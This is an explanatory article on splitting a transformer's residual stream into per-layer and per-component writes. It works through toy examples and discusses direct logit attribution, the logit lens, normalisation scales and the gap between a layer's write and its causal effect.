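# Splitting the residual stream into per-layer contributions, and what the split shows about computation

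## The residual stream as a running sum

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer computes a new vector from the stream and adds it to the stream. The final state is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and one vector from each layer. Anyone who can run the model can record these vectors and see how much each layer contributed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, use this split constantly, but it is less clear how much it reveals about the computation itself.

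### One token through the model

GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is so small, has 12 layers and a stream 768 numbers wide. For each token, the stream starts as the sum of two learned vectors, the token's embedding and a vector that encodes its position in the text. The model needs the position vector because, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains, a transformer has no built-in way to track word order.

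Each layer then applies two sublayers in turn. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, using several heads that run in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). Each head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from their streams, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) sublayer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

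After the last layer, the model normalises the final state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. This produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### The additive identity

Normalisation also happens inside the network, and its placement matters a good deal here. Most modern language models normalise the input of each sublayer and leave the stream itself alone. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the update for such a model in four lines, where h_l is the state that enters layer l:

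```
a_l     = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))
ĥ_l     = h_l + a_l
m_l     = MLP_l(Norm(ĥ_l))
h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l
```

The vectors a_l and m_l are the writes of the two sublayers. Putting the second line into the fourth gives

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

Now start from the embedding, h_0, and keep substituting. The first layer gives h_1 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0. The second gives h_2 = h_1 + a_1 + m_1, which is h_0 + a_0 + m_0 + a_1 + m_1. After all L layers:

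h_L = h_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_(L−1) + m_(L−1))

Every write appears in the sum exactly once, with a weight of 1. Subtracting the state before a layer from the state after it gives the whole layer's write, since h_(l+1) − h_l = a_l + m_l. Both the sum and the subtraction are exact, apart from floating-point rounding.

A made-up model with two layers and a stream of only two numbers shows the bookkeeping.

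| Term | Vector | Stream after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| h_0 (embedding) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| a_0 | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| m_0 | (0, −1) | (3, 1) |
| a_1 | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| m_1 | (−1, 2) | (3, 4) |

Real models have more terms, but still a manageable number. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) counts 24 residual updates in GPT-2 small, two per layer, so the final state has 25 terms including the embedding. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 36 layers, a stream 2,880 numbers wide, and a normalisation before every sublayer. At two updates per layer, it has 72 updates. This model's MLPs are "mixtures of experts", in which a router picks 4 of 128 small MLPs for each token, but their output is still added to the stream.

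Each attention sublayer's contribution can be split further into one term per head. Textbooks usually describe the sublayer as concatenating its heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one output matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results. GPT-2 small then has 157 terms (144 from heads, 12 from MLPs and the embedding), ignoring a few constant bias vectors.

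The identity holds only in some architectures. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., 2016) derived the same sum for image-recognition networks and stated the two conditions it needs. The path that carries the old state forward must leave it unchanged, and nothing may act on the total after the addition. The original transformer of 2017 fails the second condition because it normalises the stream after each addition. GPT-2 meets it by moving the normalisation to each sublayer's input. If an architecture broke the first condition by multiplying the carried state by some factor λ at each layer, a write from layer 3 would reach the end multiplied by the λ of every later layer, instead of having a weight of 1.

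Some of the largest open models of 2026 depart from the plain sum in roughly this way. DeepSeek (2026) gave its V4 models several parallel streams, held as the rows of a matrix X_l, with the update X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l). Here F_l is the layer, A_l blends the streams into its input, C_l spreads its output back over them, and B_l mixes the streams with one another. The same substitution as before still gives an exact sum, but each layer's output is now multiplied by its own C and by every later B. The model computes these matrices partly from its current state, so the weights differ from one text to the next. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate design, which replaces the fixed weights of 1 with learned weights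 on the outputs of earlier layers. Kimi uses it in K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Directions, and the tools that find them

To ask how much of some property a state carries, researchers measure the state against a direction. This takes a little geometry.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The final state in the table, (3, 4), has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (0.8, 0.6) = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Since (0.8, 0.6) has norm 1, 4.8 measures how far the state extends in that direction. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, 4.8 is also the sum of one signed contribution from each term in the running sum. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms, here 4.8 / (5 × 1) = 0.96. It depends only on the vectors' directions,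 and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Csordás and colleagues use the cosine between a layer's write and the stream it is added to as a rough guide to what the write does. They read a positive cosine as strengthening something already present, zero as adding something new, and a negative cosine as erasing. In the table, m_0 = (0, −1) is added to (3, 2) and has a cosine of about −0.55 with it, so it counts as partial erasure. They caution that models probably store far more features than the stream has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles, and that when a layer erases one thing while adding another, the cosine will show only the erasure.

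A feature direction is a direction in the stream that researchers take to stand for a property of the text, such as sentiment. If (0.8, 0.6) stood for positive sentiment in the made-up model, the state (3, 4) would score 4.8, while (3, −4), which is just as long, would score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Researchers use directions rather than single entries of the vector because, at least on Elhage and colleagues' simplified account, nothing in the architecture makes any single entry special. They observe that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Whether a particular direction does stand for sentiment has to be tested by experiment.

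Probes and sparse autoencoders are trained tools that come up repeatedly in this work. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains on internal vectors with known labels, such as "positive review" or "negative review". Its weights supply a candidate feature direction. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each internal vector from a few directions out of a very large learned set, and researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction to guess what it stands for.

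A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it models a step of computation rather than a state. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a type of transcoder. The largest version gave the same top next token as the original model on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. That is respectable for a replacement made of interpretable parts, but the two still disagreed on the other half.

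### Where the picture came from

The addition comes from computer vision, where the aim was to train very deep networks well, not to interpret them. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the block y = F(x) + x, in which the layers learn only a correction to their input. That design still applied a nonlinear function to the total after each addition, and a 2016 follow-up by He and colleagues moved the function inside the branch that computes F. When they halved both the carried state and the new term at every block of a 110-layer network, its error on a standard image test rose from 6.61% to 12.35%. Networks trained better when the sum was passed on without rescaling or a nonlinearity, and language models inherited this design.

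*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. A larger version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers, and its last step converts the final state into scores for 50,257 tokens. The logit lens applies that last step early, to the state after layer 12 or layer 33, for example, and prints the tokens that score highest. These tokens were typically nonsense at first, then words of the right grammatical type, then good guesses well before the final layer. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess at the next token was "oreceptor", and the top guess in later layers was the correct "oregressive".

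The logit lens might not have worked, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function. Applying the last step to the middle states would then give meaningless results. Nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer only adds to what is there, which tends to keep all the layers in the same coordinates. This tendency has exceptions, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on two other families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Nostalgebraist had also warned from the start that the logit lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

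The name "residual stream" and most of the vocabulary around it became standard through the work of Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They started from the same structure as the logit lens but concluded that the running total was the wrong thing to study. Because the total is a sum, one can follow each part separately to the logits, and the per-layer split grew out of that idea. To keep the mathematics simple, they worked mainly with toy models of one or two layers that had attention but no MLPs, and they left out normalisation. They acknowledged that the missing MLPs were a major weakness.

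Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate, with no processing of its own. A sublayer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix and "writes" by adding its result. What an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something removes it, so the stream's dimensions behave like shared memory, which is in short supply. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers have another 100 that read from it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. If so, a large write early in the network may not last to the end.

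Another reason for care is that the derivation of the identity doesn't depend on what Attention_l or MLP_l computes, so the identity would hold just as well for a network with random weights. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* writes out much the same sum, in which every term has a coefficient of 1, and asks how it is useful.

Suppose layer 20 writes strongly along the sentiment direction at the last token of a film review. The MLP in that layer may have computed the sentiment from the words. Or an attention head in that layer may have copied it from an earlier token, where layer 6 had already written it. Elhage and colleagues consider moving information between tokens the fundamental thing that heads do. Layer 20 could add the same vector in both cases, so the sum would contain the same term. The sum shows exactly what each layer added, but most people who look at it want to know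 what each layer computed. How much can the sum show about that, and what other evidence is needed?

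## How a layer's write is isolated and scored

A researcher can find what layer 20 added at the last token of a film review by running the model on the review once and subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it. The same run gives every layer's write at every token, without any change to the model.

Subtracting one state from the next can still give the wrong write. Some software applies the final normalisation before it returns the last state, so the last difference isn't the last layer's write. Rounding can also cause errors, because many models store the stream in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. If one entry of the stream is 1,000 and a layer outputs 1 there, the stored entry stays at 1,000 and the subtraction gives 0. It is safer to record each sublayer's output directly and check that the outputs add up to the final state.

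### Heads, source tokens and neurons

One more recording, taken between the attention and MLP sublayers, splits the layer's write into a_l and m_l. The attention write is in turn a sum over heads, and each head's write is a sum over the tokens it attends to:

```
write of a head at token t = Σ_j A(t, j) · Norm(h_j) W_V W_O
```

Here h_j is the stream at token j as it enters the layer, A(t, j) is the head's attention weight from t to j, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. If a head at the end of the review puts a weight of 0.7 on "dreadful" and 0.3 on "film", its write is 0.7 times the vector from "dreadful" plus 0.3 times the vector from "film", and a researcher can score the two parts separately.

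*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) used this split to study grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and the paper's method traced that preference to "report", the subject of the sentence.

Partway through the network, the stream at the position of "report" also holds information that earlier heads copied in from other tokens, so the split by source token is really a split by source position. To credit the input words themselves, Ferrando and colleagues estimated how much of each position's stream came from each word and divided that position's contribution in the same proportions. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's stream and a quarter of the second's, so it gets 10 × ½ +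 4 × ¼ = 6. This correction helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction. Unlike the split by position, it rests on an estimate of how the words mix.

An MLP's write is a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the neuron's fixed output vector multiplied by its activation. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which the activation is the product of two numbers. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) write out the sum for this case in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, and it still has one term per neuron.

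All these splits take the measured attention weights and activations as given, so they show exactly which vectors went into a write, but not why the head attended to "dreadful" or why a neuron was active.

GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector after each sublayer's output matrix. This vector is part of the sublayer's write but doesn't belong to any head or neuron. TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library, gives the accumulated biases a separate row in its full decomposition (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). The MLP biases stay inside the MLP terms unless the user splits the MLPs into neurons, which moves those biases to the bias row. A head's values can also have a bias. Since the attention weights add up to 1, this bias adds the same vector whichever tokens the head attends to. Without these constants, the heads' scores don't add up to the sublayer's.

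### The frozen scale

Everything so far has been addition, but the final normalisation rescales the state. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain.

A new made-up model has a stream of two numbers and gains of 1. The embedding is (0, 2), the three writes are (3, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), and the feature direction is (1, 0). The embedding and writes add up to (2, 4), whose RMS is √((4 + 16) / 2) = √10 ≈ 3.162. After normalisation, the state's score along the feature is 2 / 3.162 = 0.632. Dividing the first entry of each of the four vectors by 3.162 gives contribution scores of 0, 0.949, −0.632 and 0.316, which add up to 0.632.

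The factor 3.162 depends on all four vectors together. If a researcher normalised each term by its own RMS instead, (3, 0) would be divided by 2.121 and (1, 1) by 1. The scores would be 0, 1.414, −1.265 and 1, for a total of 1.149, which is nearly twice the true value. Researchers usually measure the factor in the actual run and apply it to every write. This is the frozen scale, and the comments in the TransformerLens code give the same reason for using it, that the whole stream at a token shares one factor. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm and first subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. This subtraction can be applied to each write separately without changing the total.

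The frozen scale makes every score depend on the rest of the run. Suppose the toy model had one more layer, which wrote (0, 4). That write has no component along the feature, but it changes the final state to (2, 8) and raises the RMS to 5.831. The score of the first write falls from 0.949 to 0.514, although the write itself is the same. Deleting a write would also change the RMS, so its contribution score doesn't measure the effect of deleting it.

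The scale also depends on where in the network the state is read. The toy's second layer reads the state (3, 2), whose RMS is 2.550, so the first write scores 3 / 2.550 = 1.177 there. That score, rather than 0.949, is the one to use for what the second layer had available.

### Scoring writes against output tokens

Very often the direction of interest is an output token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised final state. If u is the token's vector, g the gains and s the frozen scale, the logit splits as

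```
logit = (u ⊙ g) · h_0 / s  +  Σ_i (u ⊙ g) · w_i / s  +  constants
```

where w_i runs over the writes and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Direct logit attribution reports the terms of this sum. "Direct" means that it counts only what a write adds to the logit on its own. As Jantsch and colleagues note, it leaves out whatever the write does by way of later layers, which makes it less informative about early layers.

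Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a write that raises every logit by 5 scores 5 for every token but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. One remedy is to score the difference between two tokens' logits, as Ferrando and colleagues did with "has" and "have". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) instead subtracts the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary from u, so a write's score is how much more it raises the chosen token's logit than the average logit.

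In *Logit Prisms*, Nguyễn (2024) uses this method to trace a prediction back to a token embedding in gemma-2b, a small Google model with 18 layers. For the prompt "The capital city of France is", the attention write in layer 15 contributed much more to the logit for "Paris" than to those for the other capitals tested. Splitting that write by head and source token pointed to head 6 reading from "France". Nguyễn then split the stream at "France" into its own writes and found that the largest part of head 6's contribution came from the embedding of "France" itself. This route from embedding to answer was a single linear map. When Nguyễn applied the same map to the embeddings of eight other countries, it picked out their capitals as well.

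The last step, the test on other countries, is the most important evidence because it could have failed. The earlier steps only account for one logit on one prompt.

A layer's score can be easy to interpret even when the contributions of its individual neurons are not. For the prompt "7+2=", the MLP write in layer 16 stood out, with a much higher score for 9 than for any other digit. Most of that MLP's 16,384 neurons were inactive, and no single active neuron accounted for the preference for 9. One neuron separated odd digits from even ones, another favoured 7, and the contributions of others rose and fell in waves across the digits. Added together, the contributions were highest for 9.

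### Subtracting a dataset mean

Researchers often subtract the average state over some dataset before scoring, so that zero means "typical of this dataset". The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so this is the same as subtracting each write's own average from it. The writes' scores still add up to the total score, but they can be very different from the scores without the subtraction.

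Suppose that over a dataset the toy model's embedding averages 0 along the feature, and its three writes average 2.8, −2.6 and 0.2, so the average state is 0.4. For the text above, the writes were 3, −2 and 1. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and dividing by 3.162 gives scores of 0.063, 0.190 and 0.253. The first write, which had by far the largest score, now has the smallest, and the second write's score has changed from negative to positive.

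Both sets of scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. The first layer writes about 2.8 along the feature on almost any text, which helps explain why the state is where it is, but not why this text scores higher than others. Someone who wants to know how a model tells positive reviews from negative ones will usually prefer the scores with the mean removed. Those scores depend on the dataset, since the average over film reviews differs from the average over Wikipedia. Any constant vector, including the output biases, drops out completely if one subtracts the mean before dividing by the scale.

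Chen, Plaat and van Stein found the same issue with a method that starts from direct logit attribution and passes the credit backwards through the network. In their test, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. First-layer components got a lot of credit on these prompts, but just as much on matched prompts without the task. The components that earlier causal experiments had tied to the task lost much of their credit on the matched prompts, so the two groups couldn't be distinguished by a high score alone.

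### Norms, cosines and the growth of the stream

When researchers have no direction in mind and just want to know how much a layer does, they report the norm of its write relative to the norm of the stream, or the cosine between the write and the stream. The table below gives these measures for the toy model. Its last column gives the feature's value after each write, read from the state divided by its own RMS.

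| Term | Stream after it | Contribution score | Norm relative to stream | Cosine with stream | Reading of the state so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Write 1: (3, 0) | (3, 2) | 0.949 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.177 |
| Write 2: (−2, 1) | (1, 3) | −0.632 | 0.62 | −0.50 | 0.447 |
| Write 3: (1, 1) | (2, 4) | 0.316 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.632 |

The third write has the highest cosine but the smallest absolute score because it mostly extends the stream in the stream's existing direction, which was not the feature direction. Relative norm and cosine describe how a write changes the stream as a whole, so neither can replace a score along a particular direction.

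Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's write relative to the stream, and the cosine between the two. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model with 80 layers, on ten maths word problems. The relative size stayed about the same through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially in attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. The cosine changed at about the same depth as the drop. After the earliest layers, writes in the first half mostly pointed against the stream, while those in the second half mostly pointed along it.

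Raw norms would have given a different impression, because the stream gets longer with depth. After adding w to h, the squared norm is ‖h‖² + 2 h·w + ‖w‖², so the norm falls only if the write points against the stream strongly enough that h·w < −‖w‖²/2. In the toy model, only the second write meets this condition, and the norm falls from 3.61 to 3.16. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the stream as having a built-in bias towards growth. It adds that writes tend to correlate positively with the stream, which is natural given that every layer takes the stream as its input.

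If the writes were independent random vectors of norm 1, the cross terms in the stream's squared norm would average out, and its norm would grow to about √L after L writes, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out. A hundred such writes would give a norm of about 10.

By 2023, researchers had found that the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in a range of open models. In the 48-layer GPT-2, it rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it nearly five times as large. Adding writes of equal size can't produce this growth, so the writes must get longer too. In that model, they grow at about the same rate as the stream through most of this range. The first token of a text is an exception because its norm follows a different curve, and in some models the norm shrinks over some of the layers.

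A write in layer 41 of that model therefore has to be nearly five times as long as one in layer 5 to turn the stream by the same angle. A plot of raw norms would make the late layers look dominant even if every layer changed the stream equally in relative terms. Relative norms avoid this, but averaging them over tokens hides some variation. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* argues that a layer can match the size of its write to the stream's norm only on average, because it receives only the normalised stream. On a token with an unusually long stream, the same write is smaller relative to the stream.

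Contribution scores at the end of the network instead divide every write by the same final scale. Because the stream grows with depth, early writes tend to get small scores. These scores accurately describe the final state, where early writes are a small part of the sum, but they are a poor guide to how large those writes were relative to the stream that the next few layers read, when the stream's norm was much smaller.

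### Reading the state so far

Direct logit attribution scores each write separately, whereas the logit lens converts the whole sum up to a given layer into logits, recomputing the normalisation each time.

TransformerLens includes a small demonstration on an 8-layer model trained on children's stories, with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". In the embedding, 4,442 tokens score higher than " road". That number is down to 78 in the state entering the seventh layer, rises to 387 in the state entering the eighth, and ends at 6. These figures describe the running total at each point. To find what each layer added, one might subtract each figure from the next.

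In the toy model, the lens readings are 0, 1.177, 0.447 and 0.632, so the differences between successive readings are 1.177, −0.729 and 0.185. The contribution scores were 0.949, −0.632 and 0.316. Both sets add up to 0.632, apart from rounding, but the individual values disagree because each lens reading uses a different RMS. Each difference therefore reflects how the layer changed the stream's length as well as what it wrote along the feature. Differences in any quantity that can be measured at every state add up to the total change, so an exact sum is weak evidence that a particular split is the right one.

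Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, used this property to split a token's probability, which direct logit attribution can't do because softmax is not linear. The method builds on integrated gradients, a standard way to explain how a function changes between two points by moving from one to the other in small steps, multiplying the function's gradient by each step, and adding up the results. In IG-Lens, the function is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the target token. The path starts from an average state and runs in a straight line to the state after the first chosen layer, then to the state after the next, and so on to the end. Each layer's score is the change in this probability along the segment that ends at that layer's state. The function includes both the normalisation and the softmax, so nothing has to be frozen.

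Integrating a gradient along a path gives the function's value at the end minus its value at the start, so Nguyen's default version computes no gradients. A layer's share is the lens probability at that layer minus the lens probability at the previously chosen layer. If the toy feature were the logit of a token with only one competing token, whose logit is 0, the probabilities after the embedding and the three writes would be 0.500, 0.764, 0.610 and 0.653. With the embedding as the starting point, the writes would get shares of 0.264, −0.154 and 0.043.

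Nguyen tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it answered "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "capital", the method assigned 0.959 of the probability to layer 12 and −0.081 to layer 14. But layer 12 was the first layer in the chosen set, so its share covers everything from the starting point through layer 12. Adding layer 8 to the set could have reduced that share considerably. Nguyen acknowledges this, and also that the method ignores a layer's effects through later layers. The paper proposes to test whether disabling the layers with large shares lowers the probability most, but it doesn't report a result. IG-Lens's shares of the probability are exact, but it is not yet known whether they identify the layers that matter.

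### Architectures that change the sum

The procedure needs adjusting for models that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, and OLMo 2 normalises only the output. In both, the write is the normalised output, so subtracting successive states still gives the right vector, but recording the raw output of the attention or MLP matrix does not. Splitting the write into heads or neurons also requires a second frozen scale, because the output normalisation divides all their contributions by a common factor.

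*LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several other designs that use rescaling to keep the stream from growing. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies each block's normalised input by 1/√(ℓ+1), where ℓ is the block's position in the stack. This changes what the block computes, but the stream is still a sum of separate contributions. That also holds for methods that shrink each block's update, as long as one records the update after shrinking it.

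Hyper-connections, the family of designs behind the parallel streams in DeepSeek's V4 models, require more work. With the update X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l), subtracting X_l from X_(l+1) no longer isolates the layer, because the difference also contains the effect of B_l mixing the streams. One has to record the layer's output F_l directly. If the model finally combines the streams with a row of weights r, the output of layer i reaches the end multiplied by

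```
c_i = r B_(L−1) … B_(i+1) C_i
```

which is a single number. Since the matrices vary with the text, a researcher has to measure them in the actual run and hold them fixed, as with the scale.

DeepSeek's variant constrains each B to be approximately doubly stochastic: its entries are non-negative, and every row and column adds up to 1. *xHC* (2026) explains that without this constraint, the product of many mixing matrices can amplify signals or make them fade. If the model also combines the streams with equal weights, so that r is a row of ones, then rB = r. The mixing matrices then drop out of the formula, and c_i is the sum of the entries of C_i. Even without equal weights, the mixing may have less effect than the formula suggests. According to *cmHC* (2026), earlier work found that the learned matrices often stay close to the identity, in which case the streams hardly interact. *cmHC*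 treats this as a defect and proposes a way to force more mixing, so later models may be harder to decompose.

*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari et al., 2026) shows that in Attention Residuals, the design in Kimi's K3, each layer has its own set of weights on the earlier outputs. There is therefore no single running total. The output of layer 3 might have a weight of 0.4 in the input to layer 10 and 0.05 in the input to layer 20. Subtracting one layer's input from the next would then mix the new output with changes in the weights on all the old ones. Each of these inputs can still be split into per-layer contributions, using the weights measured in that run, but no layer has a single share that holds for every component that later reads its output.

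González-Martínez and colleagues propose a design that keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a memory alongside it. They tested it in models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer still adds its output to the stream, so subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it isolates the layer's write. But each layer's input is the stream plus what it retrieves from the memory, so a split of the stream alone would miss part of what the layer read.

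## A layer's write and a layer's effect

A contribution score measures how much of the final state one layer supplied in a given run. This can differ from how much difference the layer made, because without it, later layers would read a different stream and might write something different. Removing layer 20, for example, would lower the sentiment score by exactly layer 20's share if every other layer still wrote the same thing.

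### Additive, but not linear

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear in, and concludes that it is additive, which is a much weaker property than linearity. Researchers often call the stream "linear" and treat this as a reason to trust tools such as the logit lens.

The residual stream is a running sum, so its final state is the sum of the writes. This additivity implies neither linearity nor independence, and a transformer has neither. Linearity would mean that doubling a layer's input doubles its write, and that adding two inputs adds their writes. Independence would mean that changing one write leaves the others unchanged.

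Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream after layer 6, which is a common way to steer a model's behaviour. If the later writes were independent of the stream at that point, the final state would move by exactly v. What happens instead is

```
new h_L = h_L + v + (changes in every write after layer 6)
```

Hewitt argues that the last term is not a simple function of v. The MLPs are nonlinear, the normalisation divides by a length that v has changed, and the attention sublayers bring in information from other tokens. The sum still holds after the edit, but the vectors in it have changed.

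His second argument concerns a network with no residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the state. Its final state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. So if being such a sum made a network linear in any useful sense, every neural network would be linear.

Hewitt also rejects the weaker claim that each sublayer reads and writes linearly. He points out that starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear. He gives the MLP as Norm(W₂ σ(W₁x)), where the normalisation comes after the second matrix, so the write isn't linear even in the activations of the MLP's own neurons.

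Many models don't normalise the MLP's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the MLP formulas of four models, and only Gemma 2's includes this step. In Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the write is linear in the activations. But the activations are still a nonlinear function of the stream, so Hewitt's main argument doesn't depend on the extra normalisation.

### What the residual path guarantees

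The comparison with a network that has no residual connections is less damaging than it looks, because the two networks give layer 6's output different weights in the final state. Without residual connections, that weight is 0, so changing the output while holding every later output fixed wouldn't change the final state. In a transformer, the same experiment moves the final state by exactly v. A layer's write stays in the residual stream to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

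The default applies only at the token where the layer wrote. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that a write at any token before the last can reach the last token's prediction only through at least one attention head. They add that every change in the logits must eventually arrive along a residual path, as a change in what some component writes at the last token.

Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works, and thinks residual connections may make it easier for a model to learn functions that respond well to such edits. But he objects to people citing the architecture as if it guaranteed this. He would rather they judge the logit lens, steering and sparse autoencoders by their results.

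Part of the computation becomes linear if one holds the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from a given run. Each attention head is then a fixed linear map, so doubling the write from layer 6 doubles what a head in layer 9 passes on from it. The MLPs remain nonlinear, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with transcoders. For a single prompt, the input to each transcoder feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

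This holds only near the run that supplied the frozen values. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Freezing the attention weights also hides any effect a token has by changing where the heads attend. In one of their examples, the prompt contains the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its abbreviation, which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence in the trace, and they suspect it mostly acted through the attention weights.

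### Two ways to remove a write

Removing a layer's write can change what later layers write, so the write's effect has two sensible definitions, both of which McGrath and colleagues take from causal inference. The direct effect is the change in the output from removing the write while keeping all later writes as they were. The total effect is the change from removing the write and letting all later layers recompute.

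The toy model from the previous section shows how much a layer's write and its effect can differ. The embedding (0, 2) and the writes (3, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 1) add up to (2, 4). The reading along the feature direction (1, 0) is 0.632, and the first write has a contribution score of 0.949. The table shows how removing that write changes the reading under several assumptions about the rest of the network.

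| After removing (3, 0) | Final state | Divided by | Reading | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later writes fixed, scale frozen | (−1, 4) | 3.162 | −0.316 | 0.949 |
| Later writes fixed, scale recomputed | (−1, 4) | 2.915 | −0.343 | 0.975 |
| The second write loses its −2 | (1, 4) | 2.915 | 0.343 | 0.289 |
| The third write disappears | (−2, 3) | 2.550 | −0.784 | 1.417 |

With the later writes fixed, the drop is 0.975 if the normalisation recomputes its scale. If the scale is also frozen, the drop equals the contribution score. McGrath and colleagues prove that, for any logit, direct logit attribution with a frozen scale equals the direct effect of replacing a write with zeros. If the replacement is a write from another text, the direct effect is the difference between the two writes' scores.

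In the third row, the second layer writes −2 in response to the first write, so removing the first write also removes the −2. The total effect is therefore 0.289, less than a third of the contribution score. In the last row, the third layer builds on the first write and adds nothing without it, so the total effect is larger than the score.

The original run contains the same four vectors with the same contribution scores in all of these cases, whether the second layer was reacting to the first or would have written −2 regardless. No analysis of those vectors alone can show which is true. One has to intervene, or study the weights to find out what the second layer reads.

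### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on Llama 3.1 70B, where they had found that writes shrink relative to the stream near the middle of the network. If relative size were a good guide to importance, the second half of the network would matter less than the first.

To skip a layer, they ran the model a second time, passing the stream past that layer unchanged and letting all later layers recompute. They measured how much each later layer's write changed, as a fraction of its original size, and took the maximum over all tokens and prompts because a model may need some deep computations only occasionally. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

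Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed the writes of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the second-half layers, which write relatively little, were about as important for the model's predictions as the first-half layers.

A short vector can change a prediction if it points from one leading candidate towards another, because the prediction depends on differences between logits. The write from a layer near the end also goes straight to the unembedding, so no other layer has to relay it.

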